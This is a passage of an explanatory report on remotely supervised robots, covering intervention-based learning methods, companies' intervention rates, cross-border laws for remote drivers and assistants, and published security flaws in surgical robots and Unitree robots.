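DAgger's third step is awkward for people because they have to give the right action without being in control. Drivers steer differently when their steering has no effect on the car, or only sometimes has an effect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the driver decide when to take over. The policy drives until the driver sees trouble coming. The driver then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only these recoveries go into the training data.

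They tested this with a car that had to weave between stationary cars, both in simulation and with a real car among simulated obstacles. Each method started with 10,000 recorded actions of ordinary driving, then received five more rounds of 2,000. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain imitation. In HG-DAgger's last round, the driver supplied fewer than 2,000 corrections because the car no longer needed that many. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, possibly because the drivers had less control by then and felt a lag.

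HG-DAgger needs someone to watch all the time, which keeps the fan-out low. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) has the robot request help when a situation is new or risky. It detects new situations by training several copies of the policy on different samples of the data and measuring how much the copies disagree. It detects risk by training another network to estimate the chance of finishing the task. The robot needs both signals because a familiar situation, such as a ring halfway onto a peg, can still be easy to get wrong. The operator sets how often the robot should ask for help, such as 1% of the time, and the software adjusts its thresholds to match.

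The table shows how often a simulated robot put a ring on a peg by itself after training. Plain imitation received extra demonstrations roughly equal in amount to the help the other methods used.

| Method | Who starts an intervention | Success without help | Operator actions per attempt in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | nobody | 24% | – |
| SafeDAgger | robot, if it expects the operator to act differently | 24% | 20 |
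| LazyDAgger | robot, as above but with longer interventions | 48% | 13 |
| HG-DAgger | operator | 57% | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | robot, if the situation is new or risky | 73% | 44 |

SafeDAgger's result suggests that corrections help no more than demonstrations if they come at the wrong moments. ThriftyDAgger used about twice as many operator actions per attempt as HG-DAgger, so part of its lead may come from more data. It did save attention, though. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. They completed an average of 5.1 tasks when they had to watch all three robots, and 9.2 with ThriftyDAgger, which also left them time to play a memory game between requests.

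A larger fleet also needs a rule for which robot gets help first. To compare such rules, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, defined the *return on human effort*:

*ROHE* = (*M* / *N*) × *R* / (1 + *H*)

*M* is the number of people, *N* is the number of robots, *R* is the fleet's total reward (such as the number of tasks it completes), and *H* is the total time people spend helping. If the same people spend half as long helping and the fleet completes the same number of tasks, the return roughly doubles.

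Their own rule sends people first to robots that have stopped, then to those whose policy is most uncertain, and then to those most at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stopped robots idle, because the policy learns from a person guiding an uncertain robot but not from one restarting a stopped robot. In simulations with 100 robots, the rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. A shop with an empty shelf might not accept a delay for the sake of training, so a company has to choose between faster learning and better service.

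### Corrections on real robots

In 2022, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin introduced Sirius, a system for robots that learn as they work. In training, it gives extra weight to operators' corrections and little weight to the moments just before them, which presumably led to the problems that operators had to correct. The researchers reported a success rate on real robots 27% higher than that of the best earlier methods.

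HIL-SERL (University of California, Berkeley, 2024) combined corrections with *reinforcement learning*, in which the robot tries different movements and training favours those that lead to success. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice per task, robots succeeded nearly every time at jobs such as assembling computer parts. On average, they succeeded twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. But each task needed its own policy and practice.

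Physical Intelligence, which receives Telexistence's recordings from the Tokyo stores, applied the combination to a large general-purpose model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) explain in *π∗0.6* that they didn't rely on corrections alone because an operator who takes over disrupts the robot's work, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections can't teach the robot to work faster.

The method trains a second network to predict how many steps remain in the task. If an action brings the robot closer to finishing than the network predicted, the software labels it good. The policy then trains on all the data, including failures, with these labels, and when the robot is working, the software always requests a "good" action. Operators' corrections automatically count as good.

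On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, successes per hour more than doubled and failures roughly halved. The robot made espresso for 13 hours in a row. Training for box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which an operator intervened. Output fell after the first round but was twice the original level after the second. The robots folding T-shirts and shorts learned only from their own attempts, and their output rose by half.

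Several teams have developed these ideas further. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Physical Intelligence's method to humanoids in shops. *Training in Deployment* (2026) updates the policy during the same session in which operators correct it. It reports that in experiments on four tasks, the intervention rate fell as the robots learned.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 AgiBot robots doing eight tasks, from restocking shelves to brewing tea. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, its average score was 0.95. On the four long tasks it scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy trained only on demonstrations and 0.73 for a version of HG-DAgger. These scores give credit for each step, so they aren't the share of tasks completed. In the earlier AgiBot study, HG-DAgger had beaten reinforcement learning, most clearly at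 restocking, so neither approach is always better.

### Robots that learn from their own successes

The strongest result comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), which measures what demonstrations, corrections and the robots' own experience each contribute. AgiBot robots learned five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone with its accessories into a box. Demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3%. Corrections raised it to 81.0%, and the robots' own experience then raised it to 97.3% without further human movements to copy.

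In this last stage, the software takes up to three seconds of recordings from just before each failure. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trains the policy more often on what the robots did there. In a test with 16 robots, success at packing phones was 86.7% with this search. Without it, success was 64.2%, lower than before this stage of training began.

Six operators did the five tasks by controlling the robots remotely, and succeeded about 81% of the time. The policies therefore ended up more reliable than the people who might have corrected them. As the fleet grew, corrections also stopped bringing much improvement. On two tasks, adding more robots eventually made no difference, and on a third it made the policy worse. The team suggests there may have been too few people to watch so many robots.

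| Study and task | Robot work | Human corrections | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SOP*, restocking | 3 hours, 4 robots | yes, number not given | – | 92.5% success |
| Amin and colleagues, boxes | 1,920 attempts | in 720 attempts | – | output doubled |
| Amin and colleagues, shirts and shorts | two rounds of 300 attempts | none | – | output up by half |
| *Learning while Deploying*, long tasks | about 60 robot-hours for all eight tasks | yes, number not given | score 0.68 | score 0.91 |
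| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, packing phones | 660 robot-hours, 96 robots | none in the last stage | 79.2% success | 98.3% success |

The 96 robots still needed people to mark every attempt as a success or failure, put the objects back, and repair faults, which occurred about every 22 minutes. The robots made 9,834 attempts in just under seven working hours, or 24 a minute. If marking and resetting took a minute per attempt, that work alone would occupy 24 people, one for every four robots. A shop needs much less of this work, because the next bottle is already waiting and a camera can usually show whether the previous one is standing.

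### What companies disclose

Few figures on intervention rates are public, and almost no two measure the same thing. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies, and all of them refused to say how often their remote assistants help. Waymo reports an improvement but has not quantified it.

In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, the chief executive of Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, wrote that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time in complex city traffic. He added that reducing this further would save little money.

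Waymo has to report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles when a test driver in the car takes over, which is another kind of intervention. These reports are one of the few long-running records of interventions for any robot, although companies have some freedom in what they count.

| Machine | Reported figure | Who reported it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo store robots, 2022 | under 2% | NVIDIA | failures in restocking |
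| Tokyo store robots, 2025 | about 4% | Outsource Accelerator | unclear |
| Kiwibot delivery robots, 2019 | every 5–10 seconds | San Francisco Chronicle | route points set by operators |
| Starship delivery robots | about 1% | Starship | not defined |
| Warehouse arms | none found | – | – |
| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | 2–4% | Cruise | time with remote assistance |
| Waymo test cars, 2015 | one per 1,244 miles | Waymo | takeovers by a driver in the car |
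| Waymo test cars, 2020 | one per 30,000 miles | Waymo | takeovers by a driver in the car |
| Waymo test cars, 2021 | one per 8,000 miles | Waymo | takeovers by a driver in the car |

The two store-robot figures probably measure different things, so they don't show a trend. Waymo's rate improved 24-fold in five years and then worsened almost fourfold in 2021, when the company expanded its testing in San Francisco.

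A low rate also doesn't measure the quality of the help. The senator's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. If a company trains its software on its assistants' answers, such a mistake also enters the training data.

### A model of the shrinking share

Learning curves in other fields often follow a power law. Applied to robots, it would be

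*r* = *r*₀ × (*D* / *D*₀)^(−*b*)

where *r* is the intervention rate, *D* is all the data collected so far, *r*₀ and *D*₀ are the starting values, and *b* is the speed of learning. If the rate halves with every tenfold increase in data, *b* is about 0.3. Going from 4% to 1% takes two halvings and therefore a hundred times the data. Getting to 0.1% would take about 200,000 times the data.

Suppose the 300 Tokyo stores have collected one year of data and their robots need help with 4% of drinks. Those stores alone would need another 99 years to reach 1%. All 16,000 FamilyMart stores together would reach it in under two. But at 1,000 drinks per store per day, their robots would then need 160,000 interventions a day, compared with 12,000 for the 300 stores at 4%.

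The table generalizes this, assuming that data grows in proportion to the number of stores.

| Stores | Rate if it halves with ten times the data | Interventions a day | Rate if it falls to a tenth | Interventions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4% | 12,000 | 4% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 2% | 60,000 | 0.4% | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 1% | 300,000 | 0.04% | 12,000 |

With the slower learning, each store needs a quarter of the help it once did, but the operators have 25 times as much work in total. In general, total human work is proportional to fleet size raised to the power 1 − *b*. It grows with the fleet if *b* is below 1, stays constant if *b* is 1, and shrinks if *b* is above 1. Once the fleet stops growing, total work falls in every case, though slowly if *b* is small.

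The experiments suggest faster learning than one halving per tenfold increase. In the earlier AgiBot study, going from one robot to four over the same three hours cut failures from 19.5% to 7.5%, which gives a *b* of about 0.7. *Learning from Fleet Experience* went from 16 robots to 96 and cut phone-packing failures from 13.3% to 1.7%. That gives a *b* of about 1.2, but the 1.7% rests on two failures in 120 attempts, and the true *b* could be as low as 0.5. Waymo's total test mileage grew roughly twentyfold between 2015 and 2020, so its *b* was about 1, although better sensors and computers must have contributed.

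These estimates may not hold for long. The laboratory robots repeated the same few tasks and failed often at first, when the most common problems are the easiest to fix. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that robot learning has not yet shown a reliable scaling law like those for language and vision, largely because of the cost of physical data and the limits of simulation.

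### Whether the human share can fall to zero

Rare problems are one reason for doubt. If a problem affects one drink in a million, it will occur about once every three days across 300 stores. If the policy needs 100 corrections to learn to handle it, collecting them takes eleven months with 300 stores and less than a week with 16,000. But there are always rarer problems, and one that is ten times as rare takes ten times as long.

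Laboratory tests are also too short to reveal rare failures. The best policy succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts at packing phones, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. To show with reasonable confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company needs about 3,000 successful attempts in a row. A busy store robot could make that many attempts in three days, so companies are much better placed than researchers to measure such low failure rates.

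New products and places keep adding problems. If 5% of the drinks in a shop are new at any time and the robot fails with 10% of those, its overall failure rate can't fall below 0.5%, however well it handles the rest. The company can lower this limit only by making the robot better at handling objects it has never seen. The tests provide little evidence of this ability, because the AgiBot robots had usually trained on about 70% of the grocery items they were tested on. The policies in *Learning from Fleet Experience* worked on two robots that weren't used in training, but these were the same model doing the same tasks.

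Some jobs would remain even if robots rarely failed. A company may want a person to approve certain actions so that someone is accountable for them, even if that person almost never says no. A post that has to be filled around the clock needs the same staff whether it receives a hundred calls a day or one. Paying engineers to eliminate the last interventions may also not be worthwhile. If a $6-an-hour operator serves 50 robots, help costs 12 cents per robot-hour. Vogt made much the same argument about Cruise.

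Operators may still lose most of the work. The 96 robots cut their failures at packing phones by 92% in one working day. At that rate, a chain that sells the same drinks in every shop could plausibly get below one intervention per thousand drinks within a few years. Robots in private homes will probably need help more often, and for much longer, because nearly every new customer has a different kitchen, different clothes and different places to put them.

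## What the law says about operating machines across borders

If an operator in Manila makes a robot drop a bottle on a shop assistant in Tokyo, the operator has acted in one country and caused harm in another. Japanese law governs the safety of the shop, and Philippine law governs the operator's job. If the shop assistant claims compensation, a court may first have to decide which country's law applies.

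Compensating an injured person is usually easier than policing an operator abroad. In the European Union, for instance, courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, and the injured person can often claim from the robot's owner without finding the operator. But if the operator was drunk, police where the robot is can't test, question or arrest them without another government's help.

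This matters most on roads, where safety depends on licensing drivers and punishing bad ones. Lawmakers have therefore given more thought to remote drivers than to operators of store robots, and several want remote drivers to be in the same country as the vehicle.

### Germany's five-year trial

Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, under the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). This transport ministry ordinance expires after five years. It covers cars, vans, buses and trucks under direct control, and requires the operator and the equipment to be in Germany.

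A company needs three approvals. First, the federal motor transport authority issues a permit for the vehicle with its remote-control equipment. A state authority then approves the area where the vehicle will drive and checks that the company has enough qualified operators. Finally, the company registers the vehicle, with insurance that also covers the operator's liability. It must also pay for an independent study of how the vehicle affects traffic and the people who drive it.

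Operators must be at least 21, have held a European licence for three years without a break, and have no more than three penalty points. They take a breath test before work, and the control station continuously checks that they are paying attention. The law treats them as the vehicle's driver, and they may drive only one vehicle at a time. The company that keeps the vehicle must also employ them, so a broker like Aktoria could not lend its operators to several German fleets.

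The limit on delay is unusually precise. The camera picture's journey to the operator's screen and the command's journey back to the vehicle may together take 200 milliseconds. If they take longer, the operator has to slow down until the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have in 200 milliseconds at the original speed:

new speed = old speed × 200 / delay in milliseconds

At a delay of 250 milliseconds, a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour must slow to 40. If the delay persists, the system recalculates the limit from the lower speed, so the limit keeps falling. Even on a perfect connection, the vehicle may not exceed 80 kilometres an hour. If the connection fails, it must bring itself to a safe stop.

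These rules would make it impractical to drive a car in Berlin from Manila even if the ordinance allowed it, because the signals alone would take about 200 to 300 milliseconds to make the round trip on a real network. But an operator in Słubice, the Polish town across the river from Frankfurt an der Oder, could easily meet the limit. That person may drive a car in Frankfurt with a Polish licence, but has to cross into Germany before driving one there remotely. An operator in Munich, some 500 kilometres away, may drive the same car remotely without leaving Munich. The location rule therefore mainly excludes operators just across the border who could meet the delay limit.

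The ordinance gives no reason for the location rule. An earlier draft, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024), lists keeping jobs in Germany among the aims of its wider policy for the car industry, but it is unclear whether that is why operators must be in the country.

### Britain's advice against driving from abroad

The Law Commission (2023), an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended that the British government ban remote driving from abroad until international agreements make it possible to enforce the law against the drivers. If an operator in another country killed a pedestrian through dangerous driving, an English court could do little unless that country handed the operator over. The proposed ban is therefore aimed at the lack of enforcement rather than the operator's distance from the vehicle.

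The Law Commission's *Remote driving review* points out that British law does not expressly forbid people to drive cars they can't see. As a quick fix, the Commission suggested amending vehicle regulations from 1986 to forbid it, with exemptions for approved uses. In the longer term, it wanted to require companies to hold a licence. Those that use remote driving to support self-driving cars would be licensed under the system for such cars, while others would need a new licence as an "Entity for Remote Driving Operation".

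The advice also divides the blame for an accident. According to SCL's *Law Commission says that robust regulation needed*, remote drivers would be responsible for their driving, just like drivers inside a vehicle, but the company would be responsible for faults beyond the driver's control, such as a lost connection. Insurers would compensate victims in either case, so an injured cyclist would not have to prove whether the driver or the network had failed.

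Jesse Norman, then the transport minister, promised only to consider the recommendations carefully. Parliament later passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets up licences for companies that run self-driving vehicles with nobody in charge on board. It contains neither the ban on driving from abroad nor the separate licence for remote driving. Under the Act, a vehicle doesn't count as self-driving while a person controls it, so a remotely driven car falls outside the new system. The government does not appear to have made the quick amendment either.

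### An assistant in Michigan and a school bus in Texas

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistants. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that Waymo was the only one of seven companies to use assistants abroad, and the only one where a large share of assistants had no US driving licence. The office objected that traffic rules differ between countries and that foreign offices may fall outside US data protection and cybersecurity rules.

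A driving licence is an indirect measure of what an assistant knows. Motional employs a few assistants who could not get one because of a physical disability, though they may know the traffic rules as well as anybody. Waymo could give its assistants in the Philippines the written test for American learner drivers. That would address most of the objection about road rules, though local habits and unusual signs might still confuse someone who has never driven in the United States.

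The senator's office also cited the best-known mistake by a remote assistant, after which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus, and asked whether the assistant had held a US licence. The assistant was in the United States, in Novi, Michigan, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator.

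On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles, presumably with drivers inside, also passed it. Nobody was hurt. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, after federal regulators began looking into similar incidents.

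The case is better evidence on whether a car can reject bad advice. Waymo says its cars can, and every other company in the investigation said much the same. They can do so when their sensors can check the advice, as with a cyclist in the suggested path, but advice matters most when they can't. The car in Austin asked about the bus because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

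A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences. The police can therefore take action against Waymo whether its remote assistant is in Michigan or Manila.

### Bills in Washington

In his first letters to the companies, Markey warned that offices abroad might be "more susceptible to physical takeover by hostile actors". After publishing his findings in March 2026, he asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. He also said he would soon introduce a bill.

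The proposal that has advanced furthest covers trucks. The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill, would require remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers of driverless trucks to be in the United States or "any territory of the United States", according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). A House of Representatives committee approved it in May by 62 votes to 2.

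Distance has little to do with this rule either. An assistant on Guam, an American territory in the Pacific nearly 12,000 kilometres from Dallas, could help a truck in Texas, but an assistant in Monterrey, Mexico, could not, despite being less than 250 kilometres from Laredo, Texas.

According to the law firm Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, remote drivers and assistants would also need a commercial driver's licence. An assistant who only answers questions would therefore need the same licence as a truck driver. The driverless truck's manufacturer would normally take on the driver's legal duties, much as under the Texas law.

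Sidley thinks the location rule probably stems from the Senate hearing where Waymo disclosed its Philippine assistants. Yet the bill would not affect them, because it covers only vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds (4.5 tonnes) and those that carry many passengers or hazardous materials. Committee boundaries help explain this limit. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the committee that wrote the bill oversees how commercial vehicles operate, while another handles the design and safety of vehicles in general. The second committee's main bill on self-driving vehicles, the SELF DRIVE Act, passed a subcommittee by one vote, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026).

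| Proposal | Machines | Requirements for remote staff | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUILD America 250 Act | driverless trucks and other heavy vehicles | work in the US, commercial licence | passed House committee, May 2026 |
| SELF DRIVE Act | self-driving vehicles | – | passed House subcommittee, February 2026 |
| Markey's bill | self-driving vehicles | – | announced, March 2026 |
| District of Columbia bill | robotaxis | driving licence, possible limits on hours and on cars per operator | revised, November 2026 |

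A dash means that no details are known. None of the four is law.

The BUILD America 250 Act may not pass in its present form. After Democrats won the House in November, the campaign group Transportation for America urged Congress to drop the bill (Davis, 2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*). The objections concern spending on roads and public transport much more than remote operators. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee, has said he won't start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the next one will have to reintroduce it, but the location rule could well survive.

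Bot Auto, which develops driverless trucks, has decided to use remote assistants based in the United States (Guthrie, 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*). The federal government is working on new rules for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*).

The District of Columbia's bill addresses workload, which the federal proposals mostly do not. It would let the city's taxi regulator limit remote operators' hours and set a ratio of operators to cars, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. A ratio might have shortened the queue of stalled cars during San Francisco's power outage, but a fixed ratio would also remove much of a company's incentive to build cars that need less help.

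### China and Japan

In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that allow fully autonomous taxis to run without a safety employee on board if remote staff supervise them, with at least one person for every three cars. Waymo has about one remote worker for every 43 cars.

China also restricts foreign operators indirectly, through its data rules. Regulations from 2021 classify video of faces or number plates outside a car as important data. Companies must store such data in China and need a government security assessment before sending it abroad. An operator abroad can hardly help a car in a busy street without seeing faces and number plates, so a company would probably need that assessment before hiring one.

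Japan has allowed remotely operated delivery robots on pavements since April 2023, at up to 6 kilometres an hour. The company doesn't need a permit, but it must notify the prefecture's public safety commission in advance and say where it will operate the robot from, so the police know where to look for the operator. These traffic rules don't apply to the restocking robots in Tokyo's stores, because they are not on a public road.

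### Robots on pavements and private premises

In 2017, Virginia became the first American state to pass a law on delivery robots, and many others have followed. These laws typically limit the robots' weight and speed, and require insurance and someone who can monitor the robot or take control. The laws seldom specify where that person must be, which suits companies such as Kiwibot, whose operators are in Colombia.

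In shops, warehouses and factories, the law mostly regulates the machine and the workplace. Manufacturers have to build a safe robot, and employers have to protect the people who work near it. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to have a function that lets a supervisor stop them remotely. The supervisor may restart or move a machine only if they can see its surroundings, directly or through cameras. Manufacturers also have to protect safety functions against tampering over a network. These requirements are the same whichever country the supervisor is in.

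A warehouse in Rotterdam could therefore use operators in Manila if its robots met these requirements. The company would still be responsible for the safety of its own workers, and would have to plan for operator mistakes and lost connections. In most countries, cross-border teleoperation probably faces the fewest legal obstacles on private premises.

### Surgeons

In medicine, by contrast, two countries may each claim the right to license the same surgeon. In the United States, doctors generally need a licence from the state where the patient is. A surgeon in Paris would need an Ohio licence to operate on a patient in Ohio, even if a qualified surgeon stood beside the patient.

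A 2011 European Union directive treats telemedicine as taking place in the country where the provider is based, so a doctor in France can treat a patient in Belgium under French rules. In 2025, however, the EU's Court of Justice limited this to care that the provider gives entirely at a distance. Telesurgery also needs a team at the operating table, so it is unclear whether French rules would cover the whole operation. This question did not arise in the Chinese telesurgery trial because all of its hospitals were in one country.

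### Video from homes and streets

An operator has to see what the robot sees, which may include a customer's bedroom or a child in the street. In the European Union, letting a contractor outside the EU view these images generally counts as exporting personal data, even if the contractor stores nothing. The EU has approved Japan's data protection as equivalent to its own, but not the Philippines'. A European company that wanted contractors in Manila to operate its home robots would therefore need special contract terms, and would have to check that Philippine law allowed the contractors to follow them.

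Philippine law gives these customers little extra protection. The country's Data Privacy Act of 2012 largely exempts personal data that companies lawfully collected from residents of other countries and sent to the Philippines for processing. The exemption helps the outsourcing industry, but it leaves robot owners to rely mainly on their own country's law and the company's contract.

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has limited companies' ability to give certain countries access to large amounts of sensitive personal data. The rule covers six countries that the government considers threats, including China and Russia, but not the Philippines. An American maker of home robots could therefore hire operators in Manila without coming under the rule, but might break it by hiring them in Shenzhen.

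### The operator's labour rights

An operator's working conditions usually depend on the law of the country where the operator sits. Tokyo's minimum wage doesn't apply in Manila, and neither do Japan's rules on night work. Japanese employers must pay at least 25% extra for work between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., while the Philippine minimum is 10% extra between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Manila is only an hour behind Tokyo, so a Tokyo store that is open all night needs its Manila operators to work through the night too.

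The Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime pay in the United States, explicitly excludes work done in a foreign country. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines therefore depend on Philippine law and their contracts, although their answers affect traffic in Phoenix. They also don't need an American visa, because they never enter the country. Immigration limits meant to protect local wages don't apply to people who work through a robot from abroad.

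### Should operators have to be in the country?

Safety is the weakest reason for a general ban on operators abroad. Waymo argues that network quality matters more than distance, and remote assistance can tolerate the extra delay from abroad. Regulators can limit delay directly, as Germany does, and test operators' knowledge of local roads. These measures would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, but neither would requiring the assistant to be in the United States.

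The security argument is stronger, because a government can inspect and guard an office at home more easily than one abroad. But the difficulty varies greatly by country, and a ban on all foreign offices treats the Philippines, a treaty ally of the United States, the same as China. Attackers may also reach a domestic office remotely through its network.

A ban would protect few jobs today, given the small number of Waymo assistants in the Philippines. It would protect more if companies started to drive trucks or forklifts remotely, since each moving vehicle would need its own driver. The drivers' unions therefore have good reason to want a ban before such an industry exists. Customers would then pay more for the service, and people abroad would miss out on the jobs.

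The best argument for banning operators abroad is that the law is hard to enforce against them, but this applies much more to remote driving than to remote assistance. When the car drives itself and an assistant only advises, the law can hold the company responsible, and a court can seize the vehicles and money the company has in the country. Regulators can also make inspections abroad a condition of a licence. The US Federal Aviation Administration already certifies and inspects aircraft repair shops in other countries.

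A careless or drunk remote driver can kill someone within seconds, and fining the company may not be enough. A temporary ban on driving from abroad, like the one the Law Commission proposed, therefore makes sense for fast or heavy vehicles. Neighbouring countries with close police cooperation, such as Germany and Poland, could probably lift it first.

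## Security of the remote-control channel

A robot built for remote control has to accept commands from someone elsewhere, which gives attackers a possible way in. If its software can't distinguish the operator from a stranger, the stranger can also move its arms and use its cameras and microphones. The researchers in the cases below needed little more than a computer and, sometimes, a robot of their own. They didn't need to physically seize an operating centre abroad, the scenario that worried Senator Markey's office (2026).

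### Five places to get in

The robot runs services that accept commands, such as the Bluetooth link a new owner uses to connect it to Wi-Fi. The maker's cloud passes commands and video between people and robots, so one mistake there can expose every robot the company has sold to attack. An attacker on the network between the operator and the robot may be able to read, delay, drop or change messages. Malicious software can infect the operator's station, and a thief can steal the operator's password. If one account works for all 300 Tokyo stores, the thief can then reach the robots in all of them. Someone can also bribe the operator or deceive them, and an attacker who falsifies the camera picture could make an honest operator do the damage.

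None of the cases below began with an operator or a station, probably because researchers can buy a robot but can't easily get permission to attack an operating company's office. There is very little public evidence on how well such offices are protected.

### The surgical robot experiments

*To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, May 2015) describes attacks on Raven II, a two-armed surgical robot that 12 universities used for research. The University of Washington team connected an extra computer to the network between the surgeon's console and the robot. Students then used the robot to move rubber blocks on a pegboard while the computer interfered.

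When the computer altered their commands, even reversing the arms' movements, the students adapted within about 1.5 seconds and finished the task, though they sometimes dropped a block. Irregular delay, which an attacker can cause without understanding or forging any commands, did more harm. Three students who took 33 to 65 seconds without interference took between 72 seconds and more than 12 minutes when the computer delayed messages by varying amounts of up to 0.7 seconds.

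The robot didn't check who had sent a command, so the researchers' computer could easily take full control after observing one message. The robot then ignored the surgeon. Bonaci and colleagues thought the missing check was almost certainly an oversight and simple to correct. The emergency stop was a harder problem. Raven II halts when a command would move it too fast or too far, and the researchers could make an operation impossible by triggering this halt repeatedly. Their computer was on the same local network as the robot, and no patient was involved. Research on how to detect false commands on this robot continues in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026).

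### Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids

Unitree, the Chinese company whose G1 humanoid painted walls in the construction experiment, also sells robot dogs. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that one of them, the Go1, connected to a commercial remote-access service every time it started. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the official notice of the flaw, says the robot's documentation didn't mention the service and owners had no chance to refuse it. Anyone with the right key could control the dog and reach other devices on its owner's network.

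A researcher had publicly raised the suspicion in December 2023, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*. Unitree cancelled the key only in March 2025, two days after the full findings were published. AHA! still advised owners to remove the service because the company could issue a new key at any time.

In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published a second flaw, in the Bluetooth link of Unitree's Go2 and B2 dogs and G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots shared the same secret keys, and their software ran what it received without checking it. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the two first wrote to Unitree in May and that the company stopped answering in July. Nine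 days after they published the flaw, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

Unitree handled the next case better. In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme described another wireless takeover of the G1's developer version, which relied partly on Unitree's cloud giving a robot's secret key to any customer who asked. Unitree had closed that gap in July, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Laflamme tested the attack's spread from robot to robot on only two machines in one room. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a 1 September update reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, and Laflamme praised Unitree's quick response.

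### What the G1 sends home

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded a G1's outgoing data for ten minutes. Every five minutes, without notifying its owner, the robot sent about 4.5 kilobytes to servers the researchers describe as Chinese. The messages covered the battery, the force and temperature of every joint, and which programs were running.

It may also send sound and pictures. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) lists both among the transmitted data, but the team wrote in the shorter study that it couldn't confirm this. The team measured about 1 megabit a second on the main connection, which would add up to nearly 40 megabytes every five minutes, thousands of times more than the messages the team read. That is enough for compressed video, but the traffic figures are inconclusive because the rate may have been a brief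 peak.

Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which sells robot security and so benefits from alarming findings. Even so, the team called the G1's protection the most mature it had seen in a commercial robot.

### Backdoor or careless maintenance?

A backdoor is hidden access that a robot's maker builds in on purpose, so that the maker or someone it chooses can get in without the owner's consent. Careless maintenance access is access that engineers installed for repairs or updates and left open. Because both can use the same software, a researcher who takes a robot apart can show that the access exists but usually can't show why it is there.

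The Go1 is the hardest case to judge. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) calls its remote-access service an "apparent backdoor". Some facts support that reading. The service was undocumented and started automatically, and fifteen months passed between the first warning and the cancellation of the key. But the service is an ordinary remote-maintenance product, and none of these reports shows Unitree using it to spy on anyone. In a statement quoted in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree calls the matter a vulnerability and says hackers illegally obtained the key. That may explain how outsiders got in, but not why owners didn't know about the service. The evidence proves that the robot had hidden remote access, and it fits careless maintenance at least as well as espionage.

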